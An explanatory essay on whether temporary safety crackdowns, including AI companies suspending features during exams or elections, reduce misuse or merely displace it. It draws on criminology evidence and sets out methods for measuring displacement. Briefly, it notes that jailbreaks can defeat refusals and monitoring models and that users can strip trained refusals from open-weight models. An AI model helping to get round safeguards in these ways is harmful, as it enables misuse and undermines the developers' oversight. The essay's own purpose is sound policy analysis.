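# Do Time-Limited Safety Crackdowns Displace Misuse or Reduce It?

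## What a time-limited crackdown is and where misuse can go

On 7 June 2026, the first morning of China's university entrance exam, two newspaper reporters outside a school in Shenzhen sent a picture of a mock exam paper to Doubao, a ByteDance chatbot. They received a notice that photo question-answering was off during the exam and would return after each session (伍 and 霍, *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？*, 2026). Anyone who wanted an answer then could wait, give up or open another app.

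Doubao's closure was a small crackdown, meaning a sudden, temporary rise in enforcement or restriction above its usual level. The term comes from policing, where the criminologist Lawrence Sherman defined crackdowns as "sudden increases in officer presence, sanctions, and threats of apprehension". Sorg, Haberman and colleagues (2013) adopted his definition in *Foot Patrol in Violent Crime Hot Spots*, a study of patrols in Philadelphia. Banks do something similar when they tighten payment checks before a holiday, as do social media platforms when they moderate more strictly around an election. A crackdown's window is the period when it is in force, and baseline enforcement is the level before and after.

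The increase in enforcement has to be large enough for offenders to notice. In *The Benefits and Consequences of Police Crackdowns*, a guide for the US Justice Department, Scott warns that marginal increases in routine activity are unlikely to achieve much. He lists three ingredients (presence, sanctions and publicity) and notes that they can interfere with one another. An officer who arrests someone leaves the street to book the prisoner, and publicity may simply tell offenders which streets to avoid.

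### Six ways for misuse to move

Displacement is harmful activity that a crackdown moves instead of preventing. Criminologists usually distinguish six forms, which Hamilton-Smith's *Anticipated Consequences* sets out for people evaluating anti-burglary projects in Britain.

| What changes | Everyday example |
|---|---|
| Place | New street lights go up on one road, and a burglar works the next one |
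| Time | A pickpocket waits for the police patrol to end |
| Target | Universities warn students about pickpockets, and the thieves turn to elderly people |
| Offence | A burglar who keeps meeting good locks takes up cheque fraud |
| Tactic | A street dealer starts taking orders by phone |
| Offender | Police arrest a dealer, and somebody else takes over the corner |

Both pickpocket examples come from the European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN, 2022). The last row is contentious because the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* uses "displacement" only for changes that offenders make to keep offending, and calls the arrival of a new offender "replacement". The distinction matters little when counting harm, because a scam's victims lose the same money whoever runs it.

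Online, changing place often means changing tactic too. A fraudster who switches payment apps does both, so it is simpler to use one term, venue displacement, for activity that moves to another place, platform, tool or payment route. In temporal displacement, offenders postpone an act until the crackdown ends or, if they know the dates, act before it starts. For example, a propagandist who hears that an image generator will close for election week can make the pictures the week before.

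Window-bound misuse is useful to the offender only during the crackdown window. Cheating on an exam held in that window is an example, because the answers are useless after the exam ends. A student who is blocked from cheating can only move to another venue or give up. A fraudster who writes scam messages with a chatbot can also wait and start again when the restrictions lift.

Displaced activity may also do less damage than the activity it replaces. Criminologists call displacement benign when the new offence is less serious, rarer or less concentrated on vulnerable people, and malign when the move makes matters worse. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives an example in which crime falls by 100 offences in the target area and rises by 50 in a comparison area, a real reduction of 50. The net effect is the harm prevented inside the window and venue, minus the harm displaced, plus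 any benefit that spreads elsewhere. The places or services watched for displaced activity make up the catchment area, and the 50 displaced offences are counted only if it includes the places they moved to.

Diffusion of benefits, the last term in the sum, is a fall in harm at places or times that the crackdown did not target. Clarke and Weisburd traced it to two causes in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*. One is that offenders do not know how far a measure reaches. A bus fleet in the north of England had live cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three more, and vandalism dropped sharply across the whole fleet. The other is discouragement. On a British housing estate, coin-fed gas and electricity meters had attracted burglars. Ordinary meters replaced them only in homes that had already been burgled, yet the risk fell across the whole estate, apparently because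 a burglar could no longer count on finding cash.

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, thefts and vandalism in a university's car park fell from 138 to 65 in the year after cameras were installed, and the one lot the cameras did not cover improved as much as the other three. This spread of benefits beyond the area covered is called diffusion. Evaluators found these cases by chance. Clarke and Weisburd conceded that nobody had yet set out to measure diffusion, and the explanations for it rest on guesses about what the offenders believed.

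### Initial deterrence, decay and residual deterrence

Offenders' beliefs also determine how a crackdown's effect changes from week to week. In a hypothetical town with 100 bag thefts a week, the police double their patrols from week 3 to week 6.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols | usual | usual | double | double | double | double | usual | usual | usual |
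| Thefts | 100 | 100 | 60 | 65 | 75 | 85 | 90 | 95 | 100 |

The drop of 40 thefts in week 3 is initial deterrence, the fall in offending when a crackdown begins. By week 6 thefts are only 15 below the old level, even though patrols have not been reduced. This fading is deterrence decay. In weeks 7 and 8 the extra officers have gone, but thefts are still 10 and then 5 below the old level. This is residual deterrence, a fall that lasts after the crackdown has ended. It also decays, and is gone by week 9. If the town would otherwise have stayed at 100 thefts a week, the crackdown prevented 115 thefts while it ran and 15 afterward.

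If weeks 7 and 8 had instead brought 130 and 120 thefts, a police chief who stopped counting at week 6 would still report the same 115. But 50 of those thefts would appear to have been postponed, so the net effect would be 65.

According to Sorg and colleagues' summary, Sherman argues that a crackdown's effect fades because offenders overestimate the risk at first and gradually correct themselves. Scott adds that police forces grow less rigorous as the weeks go by. Residual deterrence also depends on offenders misjudging the risk, because some do not yet know that the patrols have left.

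### Threat, removal and lost opportunity

A crackdown can work by threatening punishment, by removing offenders or by removing the opportunity. The three behave differently once the window closes.

Police crackdowns usually work through threat. Some people stop only after an arrest, while others stop because they have heard about the arrests, and Scott suggests that perceived risk matters to some extent more than real risk. Removal is mostly a by-product, since crackdowns tend to sweep up everyone and catch the busiest offenders by chance. In a drug market, however, removal can build on itself, because each arrest leaves fewer people for the same number of officers to watch, which raises the risk of arrest for those who remain.

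Removing an opportunity works whatever the offender believes, just as a locked door stops a burglar who has never heard of the police campaign. But the effect should stop when the opportunity returns, such as when a closed feature reopens, unless the offender has lost interest in the meantime. A threat can deter people after the crackdown ends because they may still believe it.

In AI, the equivalents of patrols and locks are called safeguards, meaning anything that stops or discourages misuse of an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) separates the methods developers apply while training a model from the tools they add when building it into a product. This matters for a temporary crackdown because a company can tighten a product-level control for a week and then loosen it, whereas a change made through training is much harder to reverse on a set date.

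Refusals are the training-stage safeguard that users meet most often. The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, which removes an opportunity for misuse without punishing anyone. Filters do the same job from outside the model. These separate programs, often called classifiers, check what a user types or what the model is about to send back. *Beyond Training* (2026), a catalogue of controls on AI models in use, describes classifiers on Anthropic's servers that can stop a response and return a refusal code to the customer's software. A filter also acts as a threat if its alarms lead to action against the account and users know this.

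Both leave room for a change of tactic. A jailbreak words or disguises a request to get it past a safeguard, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) notes that jailbreaks can defeat monitoring models as well as trained refusals. A user who rewords a blocked question until it works is changing tactics, as the dealer with the phone did.

Account bans are the closest equivalent to an arrest. They remove an offender and, with enough publicity, threaten others, but they are only as effective as the barriers to opening a new account. Suspending a feature removes the opportunity for misuse but also takes the feature away from honest users. The exam closures took this approach. Xie Yongjiang, a legal scholar in Beijing whose remarks appear in Shan (2026), *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams*, described their aim as blocking the possibility of AI-assisted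 exam-taking.

Restricted access is more selective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users and particular uses. This removes the opportunity for misuse by outsiders but not by vetted users, such as a registered laboratory. If vetting includes an identity check, it also strengthens deterrence, because the company knows whom to pursue.

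All of this assumes that a company stands between the user and the model. Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's own service, so the developer can change the model, limit it or take it offline, and can watch what each customer does with it. An open-weight model is a file that anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter, and the Combating Terrorism Center stresses that nobody can recall it. A downloaded copy has no account to ban and no feature that the developer can suspend. It may come with trained refusals, but users can strip them out. The pilot of the Tech Against Terrorism Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which compares closed and open-weight models, found almost no guardrails left on models altered in this way, according to an article published by the center. The one partial exception is a copy that runs on a hosting company's servers, where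 the host can add filters. Open-weight models therefore remain available during a window, whatever the AI companies agree among themselves. Misuse that moves to them could also be malign displacement, because it leaves a service where the provider could at least see it.

### Will offenders find another way?

People who disagree about whether a crackdown will work usually also disagree about what causes offending. The criminologist Ronald Clarke, looking back on 35 years of this debate, explained the disagreement in terms of opportunity. If opportunity is one of the causes of crime, reducing it should reduce crime, but if it only determines when and where a crime happens, the crime will happen somewhere else.

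Pessimists argue that blocking one opportunity for crime doesn't remove the motive, and that other opportunities are plentiful. An addict still needs money, and a fraudster still wants it. Hamilton-Smith cites research that supports this view for committed offenders, in which people with longer and more serious criminal careers were more likely to displace their offending and more flexible in how they did it. Pessimists also have a good reply to studies that find no displacement. If thwarted burglars turn to different crimes, some to robbery, some to cheque fraud and some to drug dealing, the increase in each offence may be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation, even if every burglar is still committing crimes.

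The opposite view is that much offending is casual. People take a chance that happens to be in front of them, and when it becomes harder, many do not look for another. Germany's motorcycle helmet laws are an example. Motorcycle thefts fell steeply after enforcement began in 1980, seemingly because a thief acting on impulse had no helmet with him and would have stood out at once. Clarke reports little if any consistent sign that thieves switched to cars or bicycles. According to a summary by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, Guerette and Bowers's review of crime prevention projects found displacement in 26 percent of the instances where researchers had looked for it and diffusion of benefits in 27 percent. Displacement in time was the most common form, at 36 percent.

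Both sides of the displacement debate can cite evidence from steering locks. England required them only on new cars, and thieves moved to older ones. Germany required them on every car, and car theft fell at once and stayed down. German thieves were presumably as keen as English ones, so the difference in coverage seems the better explanation. Both results fit Clarke and Weisburd's principle that displacement depends on whether another crime yields roughly the same benefit without a disproportionate increase in risk or effort. By that principle, displacement is probably harder for a student in an exam room, who has only minutes and is forbidden to use a phone, than for a fraud ring that has a month.

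Helmet laws and steering locks, the optimists' best cases, are an imperfect guide to a crackdown because they are permanent, so nobody could avoid them by waiting two weeks. Anyone whose misuse doesn't have to happen during a temporary closure can wait for it to end.

The planner's first job is to estimate which people engaged in the misuse could wait out the crackdown and which could go elsewhere. Measurement then has to begin before the window opens, because a baseline is hard to reconstruct afterwards and displaced activity may arrive early. Next, the planner chooses the timing, including whether to announce the dates and whether to use one long window or several short ones. The planner then decides whether to close a single feature, a class of accounts or a whole service, and whether to act alone or together with competitors. The last decision is how to end the measures, and a planner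 who leaves it until the final day will make it without knowing what to look for in week 7.

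## Estimating beforehand how much misuse will move

An offender who meets a crackdown can offend anyway, wait until it ends, go elsewhere or give up. *Opportunity Makes the Thief* (Felson and Clarke, 1998), a guide for the British Home Office, describes such decisions as purposeful but rough. Offenders want something, weigh a few risks and rewards at a time and rarely have a full picture of either. Even a crude comparison of the four options predicts much of what offenders will do.

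Suppose a piece of misuse is worth 100 each to a fraudster and to a student in an exam, and the effort and risk normally amount to 40 for each of them. A crackdown raises that 40 to 110. Another service would give a worse result, worth only 70, and learning to use it would add 20 to the usual 40.

| Option | Fraudster | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Offend now | 100 − 110 = −10 | 100 − 110 = −10 |
| Wait | 95 − 40 = 55 | 0 − 40 = −40 |
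| Go elsewhere | 70 − 60 = 10 | 70 − 60 = 10 |
| Give up | 0 | 0 |

The fraudster waits, because money next week is worth nearly as much as money today. The student can't wait and switches services. If switching reduced the payoff by 35 instead of 20, the student's payoff from switching would be −5 and the student would give up, while the fraudster would still wait. Making it harder to switch can therefore work well against exam cheating but have no effect on fraud.

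### What tips the choice

Window-bound misuse is the easiest kind to predict, because offenders gain nothing by waiting for the crackdown to end. But misuse tied to a fixed date is not always window-bound. An election propagandist can prepare material early, while a student cannot ask a chatbot about exam questions before seeing them. The planner therefore has to consider both when the offender needs the tool and when the result is useful.

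An offender who waits out a crackdown adds to later harm only if they catch up afterwards. A fraudster who sends 1,000 scam messages a day, stops for a week and then goes back to 1,000 a day has sent 7,000 fewer messages. Messages have moved in time only if the fraudster sends more than 1,000 a day before or after the break. Somebody who needs a fixed sum of money might work harder to make up the loss, but the POP Center's *Step 12*, part of a manual for crime analysts, questions whether many offenders have such a fixed need. Bank robbers can get by on less money, and research found that drug addicts adapt when supplies shrink, sometimes by using smaller amounts.

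Switching involves finding another venue, paying for it and learning how it works. This takes almost no effort or money for a student who already has three chatbots on a phone. It is harder for a fraudster who has spent months building accounts that look trustworthy and would have to start again with new ones.

Displacement also depends on what offenders know about the crackdown. Someone who finds a feature closed without explanation may assume it is gone for good and look for a replacement immediately instead of waiting. Secrecy can therefore reduce temporal displacement while increasing venue displacement.

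### What makes a good substitute

The quality of the substitute is the hardest of these to judge without fieldwork. In *Understanding Crime Displacement*, Cornish and Clarke (1987) proposed judging it by "choice-structuring properties", the features of an offence that make it attractive or unattractive to a particular person. For theft, these properties include the number of targets, how easily the thief can reach them, the skill and planning required, the likely cash, the need for violence and the punishment. Offenders will probably switch only between offences that serve the same purpose and have similar properties.

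*Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, 1989) illustrates the idea with a stockbroker who can no longer profit from insider trading. The broker is unlikely to take up mugging, which demands different skills and carries different risks, but might turn to another kind of fraud if it isn't much harder or riskier, or might stop offending. Hesseling's review, *Displacement*, adds that offenders are more likely to move to targets they already know.

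When estimating displacement, the offender's purpose matters more than the legal name of the offence. Felson and Clarke point out that a joyrider, a thief who strips cars for parts and someone who wants a lift home all commit car theft, but they choose different cars for different reasons. A taxi might replace the third theft but not the other two. Similarly, a company that closes an image generator blocks both people who want to deceive voters and people who want to humiliate a classmate, and it should estimate separately how much of each group's misuse will move elsewhere.

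Cornish and Clarke's account can explain any result afterwards, because researchers can call two offences similar enough if offenders switched between them and too different if they didn't. It makes a prediction only if someone lists the likely substitutes before looking at the figures. Even then the list involves guesswork, because researchers often know little about what the offenders wanted, as Mayhew and colleagues admit in the case of motorcycle theft.

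### Adding up the net effect

With estimates of these movements, a planner can calculate the net effect:

**net reduction = B(1 − v·q − t·r) + D**

B is the number of acts the crackdown stops in its own venue during the window. Of these, v is the share that moves to another venue, and q is the harm each of those acts does relative to the original. Similarly, t is the share that moves to another time, and r is the relative harm of each of those acts. D is the diffusion of benefits, measured in the same units as B.

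Suppose a crackdown stops 1,000 acts, with v = 0.3, q = 0.5, t = 0.2, r = 1 and D = 0. Then 300 acts move to another venue and do half the usual harm each, which equals the harm of 150 original acts. Another 200 happen earlier or later and do full harm. The net reduction is 1,000 − 150 − 200, or 650. Someone who counted only acts within the crackdown's venue and time window would report a reduction of 1,000.

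With no diffusion, the benefit is zero when v·q + t·r equals 1. Since v and t are shares of the same 1,000 acts, they cannot add up to more than 1. If displaced acts are no worse than the originals, the benefit therefore cannot fall below zero, and it reaches zero only when every act moves and does as much harm as the original. A negative result requires malign displacement. In the example, raising q from 0.5 to 3 lowers the benefit from 650 to −100, and the benefit is zero when q is about 2.7.

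Two things can push q that high. The new venue may allow more damage per act, for example because nobody there removes scam accounts. Or each act may pay so little there that an offender commits two or three instead of one, and the extra acts also count toward q.

An average can also hide a small group of acts that does most of the harm. In the example, the 300 acts that changed venue did as much harm as 150 of the original acts. The total would be the same if 250 of them went to a service where each does a fifth of the usual harm and 50 went to a tool where each does double, but those 50 would account for two-thirds of the harm that moved. When offenders have several places to go, it is safer to estimate v and q for each place and add up the products.

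### Gas and suicide

One of the best-known tests of displacement in criminology concerns suicide, a deliberate act. Many people assumed that those who couldn't use one method would use another. In the 1960s and 1970s, Britain's household gas gradually lost its carbon monoxide as suppliers began making it from oil instead of coal and then switched to natural gas. Clarke and Mayhew (1988) found in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* that yearly suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides rose in most other European countries.

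We can estimate v from the yearly table that Felson and Clarke reprint. Here q is 1, since a death by another method is no smaller a loss. Between 1963 and 1975, gas suicides fell by 2,345 and suicides by all other methods rose by 324. If everyone behind that rise would otherwise have used gas, v was about 0.14. But between 1958 and 1977, gas suicides fell by 2,629 and suicides by other methods rose by 1,275, which gives a v of 0.48. The estimate depends on how suicides by other methods would have changed anyway, which we can't tell from the table.

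Felson and Clarke attribute the limited switching to the quality of the substitutes. Gas was in most homes, and the alternatives took more preparation or were harder to face. This is Cornish and Clarke's argument applied to a very different act.

The main objection is that several other countries also made their gas safe and saw no fall in total suicides. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) lists rises in the overall suicide rate of 31 percent in the Netherlands and 12 percent in West Germany. Clarke and Mayhew had already answered this objection in *Crime as Opportunity* (1989), arguing that other forms of suicide had risen in the Netherlands and Scotland for unrelated reasons, which masked the benefit of safer gas.

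The Dutch figures support much of that reply. Between 1962 and 1973, the gas suicide rate fell by 13.6 per million people, while the rate for all other methods rose by about 34 per million. Even if every prevented gas death had become a death by another method, that would explain less than half of the rise. But an outside trend strong enough to raise the Dutch rate could also have lowered the English one, so the low English estimate of v might be partly luck.

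National totals also hide differences between groups. In *The coal gas story*, Kreitman (1976) found that gas suicides fell among both sexes and at all ages, but suicides by other methods rose markedly in some groups. According to *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012*, the switch to other methods in England and Wales was clearest among women and younger men.

In a broader test, Lim and colleagues reviewed 62 studies from 26 countries and, for 29 restrictions on poisons, compared the change in deaths from the restricted poison with the change in deaths by other methods. If people had switched one for one, the slope relating the two would have been −1. It was −0.06, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.14. This is strong evidence against complete switching, though the comparison doesn't adjust for existing trends.

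People seem more likely to switch to a substitute the more it resembles what was restricted. Lim and colleagues cite research on suicide barriers at jumping sites, which found that deaths fell by 86 percent at protected sites and rose by 44 percent at unprotected ones. Total deaths by jumping still fell by 28 percent. A nearby unprotected site shares nearly all the properties of the protected one, much as a rival chatbot resembles a restricted one.

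Planners should be wary of applying these low estimates to fraud or propaganda. Many suicide attempts are impulsive, so even a delay can save a life, but a fraudster's wish for money doesn't pass in the same way.

### Helmets and motorcycle theft

In their study of West Germany's helmet laws, Mayhew and colleagues considered why people steal motorcycles before looking for displaced thefts. Someone who steals to sell can plan ahead and bring a helmet, so the law should mainly affect joyriders and people who want a ride home. For those thieves, the nearest substitutes are cars and, in some cases, bicycles, since many of the stolen "motorcycles" were mopeds.

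Police records from 1972 to 1986 show no effect on motorcycle thefts when West Germany made helmets compulsory on faster motorcycles in 1976, or when it extended the rule in 1978. Neither law carried a penalty. Thefts started to fall only after on-the-spot fines were introduced in August 1980, and they kept falling for years, probably because enforcement tightened and more people learned of the rule. By 1986 the theft rate per registered motorcycle was below 40 percent of its 1980 level.

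There were about 100,000 fewer motorcycle thefts in 1986 than in 1980. Car thefts rose by only 6,000, about as much as they had in the seven years before the fines. Even if displacement caused the whole rise, v for cars would be 0.06. Bicycle thefts jumped in 1981 and 1982 by more than displacement could explain, but by 1986 they were over 50,000 below their 1980 level.

The bicycle figures are the weaker half of this evidence. Household insurance stopped covering bicycles around 1983 or 1984, which gave owners less reason to report a theft, and better locks became available. Either change could hide some thieves who switched to bicycles. A larger problem is that all other forms of theft rose from 1.86 million to 2.26 million over the same period. Mayhew and colleagues use this increase to argue that a shrinking juvenile population did not cause the fall in motorcycle theft. But a rise of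 400,000 could also conceal many of the missing 100,000 motorcycle thefts if the thieves had moved to shoplifting and other offences. They reply that those offences are poor substitutes for someone who wants a ride, which is plausible but relies on the theory the study was meant to test.

The fall in motorcycle theft itself is better supported because it happened in several places. Thefts in London dropped from 5,280 to 3,997 in the year after a helmet law took effect in 1973, and Dutch surveys showed a similar decline after 1975. *Role of Helmet Laws in Preventing Motorcycle Theft in Madras, India* (Natarajan and Clarke, 1994) reports the same pattern in Madras. The London and Dutch studies did not test for displacement, however, so they strengthen the estimate of B but not the estimate of v.

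### Weather and the following week

A planner can learn little about t from the gas and helmet cases, because neither restriction ended. Estimating t requires a short interruption unrelated to the offenders, such as one caused by bad weather. In *The Dynamics of Criminal Behavior*, Jacob, Lefgren and Moretti (2007) used bad weather to study crime from week to week in American police jurisdictions.

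High-crime weeks usually follow one another because the underlying conditions persist, and this hides any tendency for offenders to make up for lost time. Jacob and colleagues therefore isolated the part of a week's crime that came from unusual weather and looked at crime the week after. When weather raised violent crime by 10 percent in one week, violent crime was about 2.6 percent lower in the next. For the same increase in property crime, property crime was about 2 percent lower the next week. If the effect is the same size in the other direction, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the crimes that a wet or cold week prevents happen a week later. Jacob and colleagues conclude that temporary crime prevention may achieve less in the long run than it first appears to.

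The main objection is that rain is a poor proxy for a crackdown. It keeps victims at home as well as offenders, and both may simply go out more the following week. Rain also doesn't make anyone more afraid of arrest, whereas police activity can leave residual deterrence, which would make t smaller after a crackdown than after a storm. An announced crackdown could produce a larger t, because offenders can act before it begins.

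The estimates from all three lines of research are well below 1, and Felson and Clarke write that no study had found complete displacement by 1998. But Clarke co-wrote the gas and helmet studies and the theory behind them, and he was a leading advocate of reducing opportunities for crime. Lim and colleagues' review and the weather study matter partly because they come from outside that programme. None of these studies involved a tool that offenders could replace by opening another app, so a planner should treat 0.06 or 0.14 as a low starting point for v online.

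### Predictions for four kinds of misuse

People's motives for making sexual deepfakes (fake sexual images of real people) aren't tied to a date, unlike the motives for exam cheating and election deception, although an impulsive user may lose interest. For anyone who persists, an app built to make these images is a close substitute and may have fewer limits, which could push q above 1.

The table gives predictions to test against data, and each applies to a closure at one company while its rivals stay open.

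| Misuse | Expected movement in time | Expected movement in venue |
|---|---|---|
| Exam cheating | Very low | Low in a supervised hall, high in an exam taken at home |
| Election deception | High before the window if the dates are public, low after the vote | High for organised campaigns, low for casual users |
| Payment fraud | High, before or after | High, but slower where new accounts are hard to open |
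| Sexual deepfakes | Moderate, mostly after the window | High among persistent users, possibly with greater harm |

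## Setting up the measurement before the window opens

Testing predictions like these requires counts from before the crackdown, from places it doesn't cover, and from the weeks after it ends. Without them, a fall in misuse during the crackdown is weak evidence that it worked. Suppose reports of chatbot-written scams drop from 500 to 400 in the week a company tightens its filters. The filters may have worked, but scams may also have been falling everywhere, the scammers may have switched chatbots, or the previous week may have been unusually bad. A rise is also weak evidence that a crackdown failed, because many crackdowns coincide with events that increase misuse. If exam week would normally raise cheating requests from 100 a day to 500, a crackdown that holds them at 300 prevents 200 a day, even though a before-and-after comparison shows requests tripling.

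The planner should also choose the comparison in advance, because there are many possible comparisons after a crackdown, and some make it look more effective than others do. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) pooled 16 studies, several of which gave results for more than one type of crime, period or catchment area, so there were 69,120 ways to combine the results. Crime in the target areas would have been 39 percent higher without the policing using the most favourable result from each study, and 15 percent higher using the least favourable.

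### Target, catchment and control

*Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide from the US Justice Department's community policing office (COPS), compares the target of a crackdown with a catchment area, where displaced crime might go, and a control area. The control area is a similar place that neither the crackdown nor the displacement can reach, so it shows what would have happened without the crackdown. An "area" can also be a bus network, a group of banks or Friday nights. If a company closes its image generator in one country for an election, the catchment might be rival generators in that country, and the control might be the same generator in a country with no election.

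According to the guide, a catchment must be somewhere displacement can reasonably be expected, be in proportion to the target in size, and not overlap with the control or another crackdown. If the catchment is too large, displaced acts are hard to detect among unrelated ones. Ratcliffe and Breen point out in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement* that a catchment that is too small can be worse, because the displaced acts may fall in the control area. The analyst then misses the displacement and also concludes that crime was rising anyway, which makes the crackdown look more effective.

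Ratcliffe and Breen studied a seven-week patrol operation in Camden, New Jersey. They asked officers how far a displaced offender would travel, then adjusted the catchment for barriers such as a river, marshes and gang boundaries. A catchment does not have to border the target area, since a dealer might cross an industrial district to reach the next housing project. Online, similarity matters more than distance, so the catchment should come from the planner's existing list of likely substitutes.

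Choosing a control is also difficult. The more closely a place resembles the target, the better it predicts what would have happened in the target without the crackdown, but the more it appeals to displaced offenders. Of the 44 policing studies that Bowers and colleagues reviewed, 25 had no control, and only six had a separate control for the catchment.

The Camden study compared three seven-week periods, before, during and after the operation. Equal periods make the counts easy to compare, and the third can show both postponed offences and residual deterrence. The COPS Office recommends measuring several times afterwards, because displacement may appear only gradually. If a window falls on a fixed date, the planner also needs counts from the same dates in earlier years.

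### The weighted displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson proposed a way to combine the three areas in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention* (2003). Their weighted displacement quotient compares the change in the catchment with the change in the target, after dividing both by the control:

**quotient = [(B1/C1) − (B0/C0)] / [(A1/C1) − (A0/C0)]**

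Here A is the number of acts in the target, B the number in the catchment and C the number in the control. (In the earlier formula for the net effect, B meant the number of acts stopped.) The 0 marks the period before the crackdown and the 1 the period during or after it.

Suppose A falls from 400 to 280, B rises from 200 to 220 and C stays at 1,000. The numerator is 0.22 − 0.20 = 0.02 and the denominator is 0.28 − 0.40 = −0.12, so the quotient is about −0.17. Acts fell by 120 in the target and rose by 20 in the catchment, so about a sixth of the target's reduction was displaced and the net reduction is 100.

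The next table keeps A and C the same and changes only the final count in the catchment.

| B1 | Quotient | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.17 | Diffusion of benefits, larger than the fall in the target |
| 180 | 0.17 | Diffusion of benefits, a sixth as large as the fall in the target |
| 200 | 0 | No net movement |
| 220 | −0.17 | Displacement of a sixth of the gain |
| 320 | −1 | Displacement of the whole gain |
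| 350 | −1.25 | More acts added in the catchment than prevented in the target |

Changes in the control can reverse the conclusion. If C had fallen from 1,000 to 800 while A and B changed as before, the same 20% decline would have reduced the target to 320 and the catchment to 160 without any crackdown. The crackdown would then have prevented 40 acts in the target and displaced 60 to the catchment, giving a quotient of −1.5.

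The COPS Office guide uses the example of a real neighbourhood project in Lancashire, England. Crime fell from 207 to 110 in the target and from 178 to 157 in the catchment, while it rose from 308 to 318 in the control. If both areas had followed the control, the target would have had about 214 crimes and the catchment about 184. The project therefore prevented about 104 crimes in the target and 27 in the catchment, a total of 131. The guide reports a quotient of 0.411, but its counts give 0.26 (27 divided by 104).

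The quotient is unreliable when the target barely changes relative to the rest of the city, because the denominator is then close to zero. During the Camden operation, violent crime rose by 7.7 percent in the target and 6.6 percent in the rest of the city. Although it fell by 54 percent in the catchment, Ratcliffe and Breen calculated a quotient of −108.5. Vehicle crime fell by 44 percent across the rest of the city and hardly at all in the target or the catchment. Its quotient was 2.3, which would suggest a large diffusion of benefits, but it was positive only because both areas did worse than the rest of the city. An analyst should therefore check that the denominator is clearly negative before interpreting the quotient.

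Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, stresses that the quotient is descriptive and has no built-in test for chance. In the first example above, the rise from 200 to 220 is about what random variation alone would produce. If incidents occur independently and at random, the true change in the catchment could plausibly range from a fall of 20 to a rise of 60. Even ignoring the uncertainty in A and C, the quotient could range from 0.17 to −0.5.

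### The same calculation for time

Measuring temporal displacement requires the same three parts, with periods instead of areas. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 48* describes a hypothetical crackdown that runs only at weekends.

| Days | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday and Sunday (target) | 100 | 75 |
| Monday and Friday (catchment) | 100 | 110 |
| Tuesday to Thursday (control) | 100 | 100 |

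An analyst who used Monday and Friday as the control would assume that weekend crime would also have risen by 10 without the crackdown, and would claim a reduction of 35. If those 10 crimes had moved from the weekend, the real reduction would be 15. Midweek is a safer control because it has less in common with the weekend. The quotient is (1.10 − 1.00) / (0.75 − 1.00), or −0.4, so two-fifths of the weekend reduction moved to neighbouring days.

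A single window has no untreated weekdays for comparison, so the planner needs an expected count for each period, perhaps from the same weeks in earlier years. The catchment is the time between the announcement and the start, plus a period after the end. If a company announces a two-week closure two weeks ahead, the catchment includes the two weeks before the closure and a period after it.

| Two-week period | Expected misuse | Actual misuse |
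|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement (control) | 300 | 300 |
| Announcement to start | 300 | 340 |
| Closure | 300 | 100 |
| After reopening | 300 | 320 |

The closure stopped 200 acts. Forty appear to have come early and 20 late, which gives quotients of −0.2 and −0.1 and a net reduction of 140. Counting them separately is useful because only the early acts could result from the announcement. The 20 late acts are also a net figure. For example, 50 people might have postponed their misuse while residual deterrence stopped 30 others. Weisburd and Green, in *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement*, describe the same problem for places, where displacement and diffusion can cancel out and make a catchment seem unaffected.

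Reversing the signs of the place and time quotients gives rough estimates of v and t in the net-effect formula, minus any diffusion. The quotients are based on the number of acts, so the planner still has to estimate how harmful the displaced acts are.

### Designs that use more data

The quotient uses two snapshots, while an interrupted time series uses a long run of daily or weekly counts. The analyst estimates the usual level, trend and seasonal pattern from those counts, projects them into the window, and treats the gap between projected and actual counts as the effect. A second series for the catchment can show displacement, and the weeks after the window can show a rebound.

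An interrupted time series assumes that nothing else changed when the crackdown began, which is hard to assume for an election or an exam because the event itself changes demand. A control series helps only if the analyst tests the difference between the two series. The four interrupted time series that Bowers and colleagues found modelled each area separately, so they did not directly test whether the catchment had changed more than the control. According to Ratcliffe, one of the four covered two years, which suggests that a planner may have to keep about that much data.

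When no single control is good enough, an analyst can build a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of untreated places. If a mixture of 60 percent of one country's misuse and 40 percent of another's has tracked the target country for two years, the analyst can use it to predict what would have happened there without the crackdown. The method assumes that the match would have continued and that no displaced activity reached the countries in the mixture. Rival chatbots could match well because their use follows the same school terms and news events, but misuse is likely to move to them, so including them would raise the prediction and exaggerate the crackdown's effect.

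Randomisation accounts for outside trends, but displacement still biases an ordinary trial. Carvalho and Guerra (2025) explain in *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* that standard experiments assume treatment in one place doesn't affect another. Suppose two streets have 100 crimes each, police patrol one of them and 20 of its crimes move to the other. The patrolled street then has 40 fewer crimes than the other (80 versus 120), although the patrols have prevented none.

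A better trial varies how many nearby places receive the treatment. Researchers might take 60 towns and randomly assign 20 to have no extra patrols, 20 to have them on a quarter of their busiest streets and 20 to have them on three-quarters. They would choose the streets in each town at random. The busy streets left unpatrolled in the second and third groups differ from those in the first only in having extra patrols nearby, so any difference in crime is a spillover. Comparing the second group with the third shows whether displacement grows or shrinks as coverage increases. This design assumes that offenders don't move between towns. A company could run the same trial with universities instead of towns and restricted accounts instead of patrols. It would detect students borrowing a classmate's unrestricted account, but not students switching to another company's chatbot.

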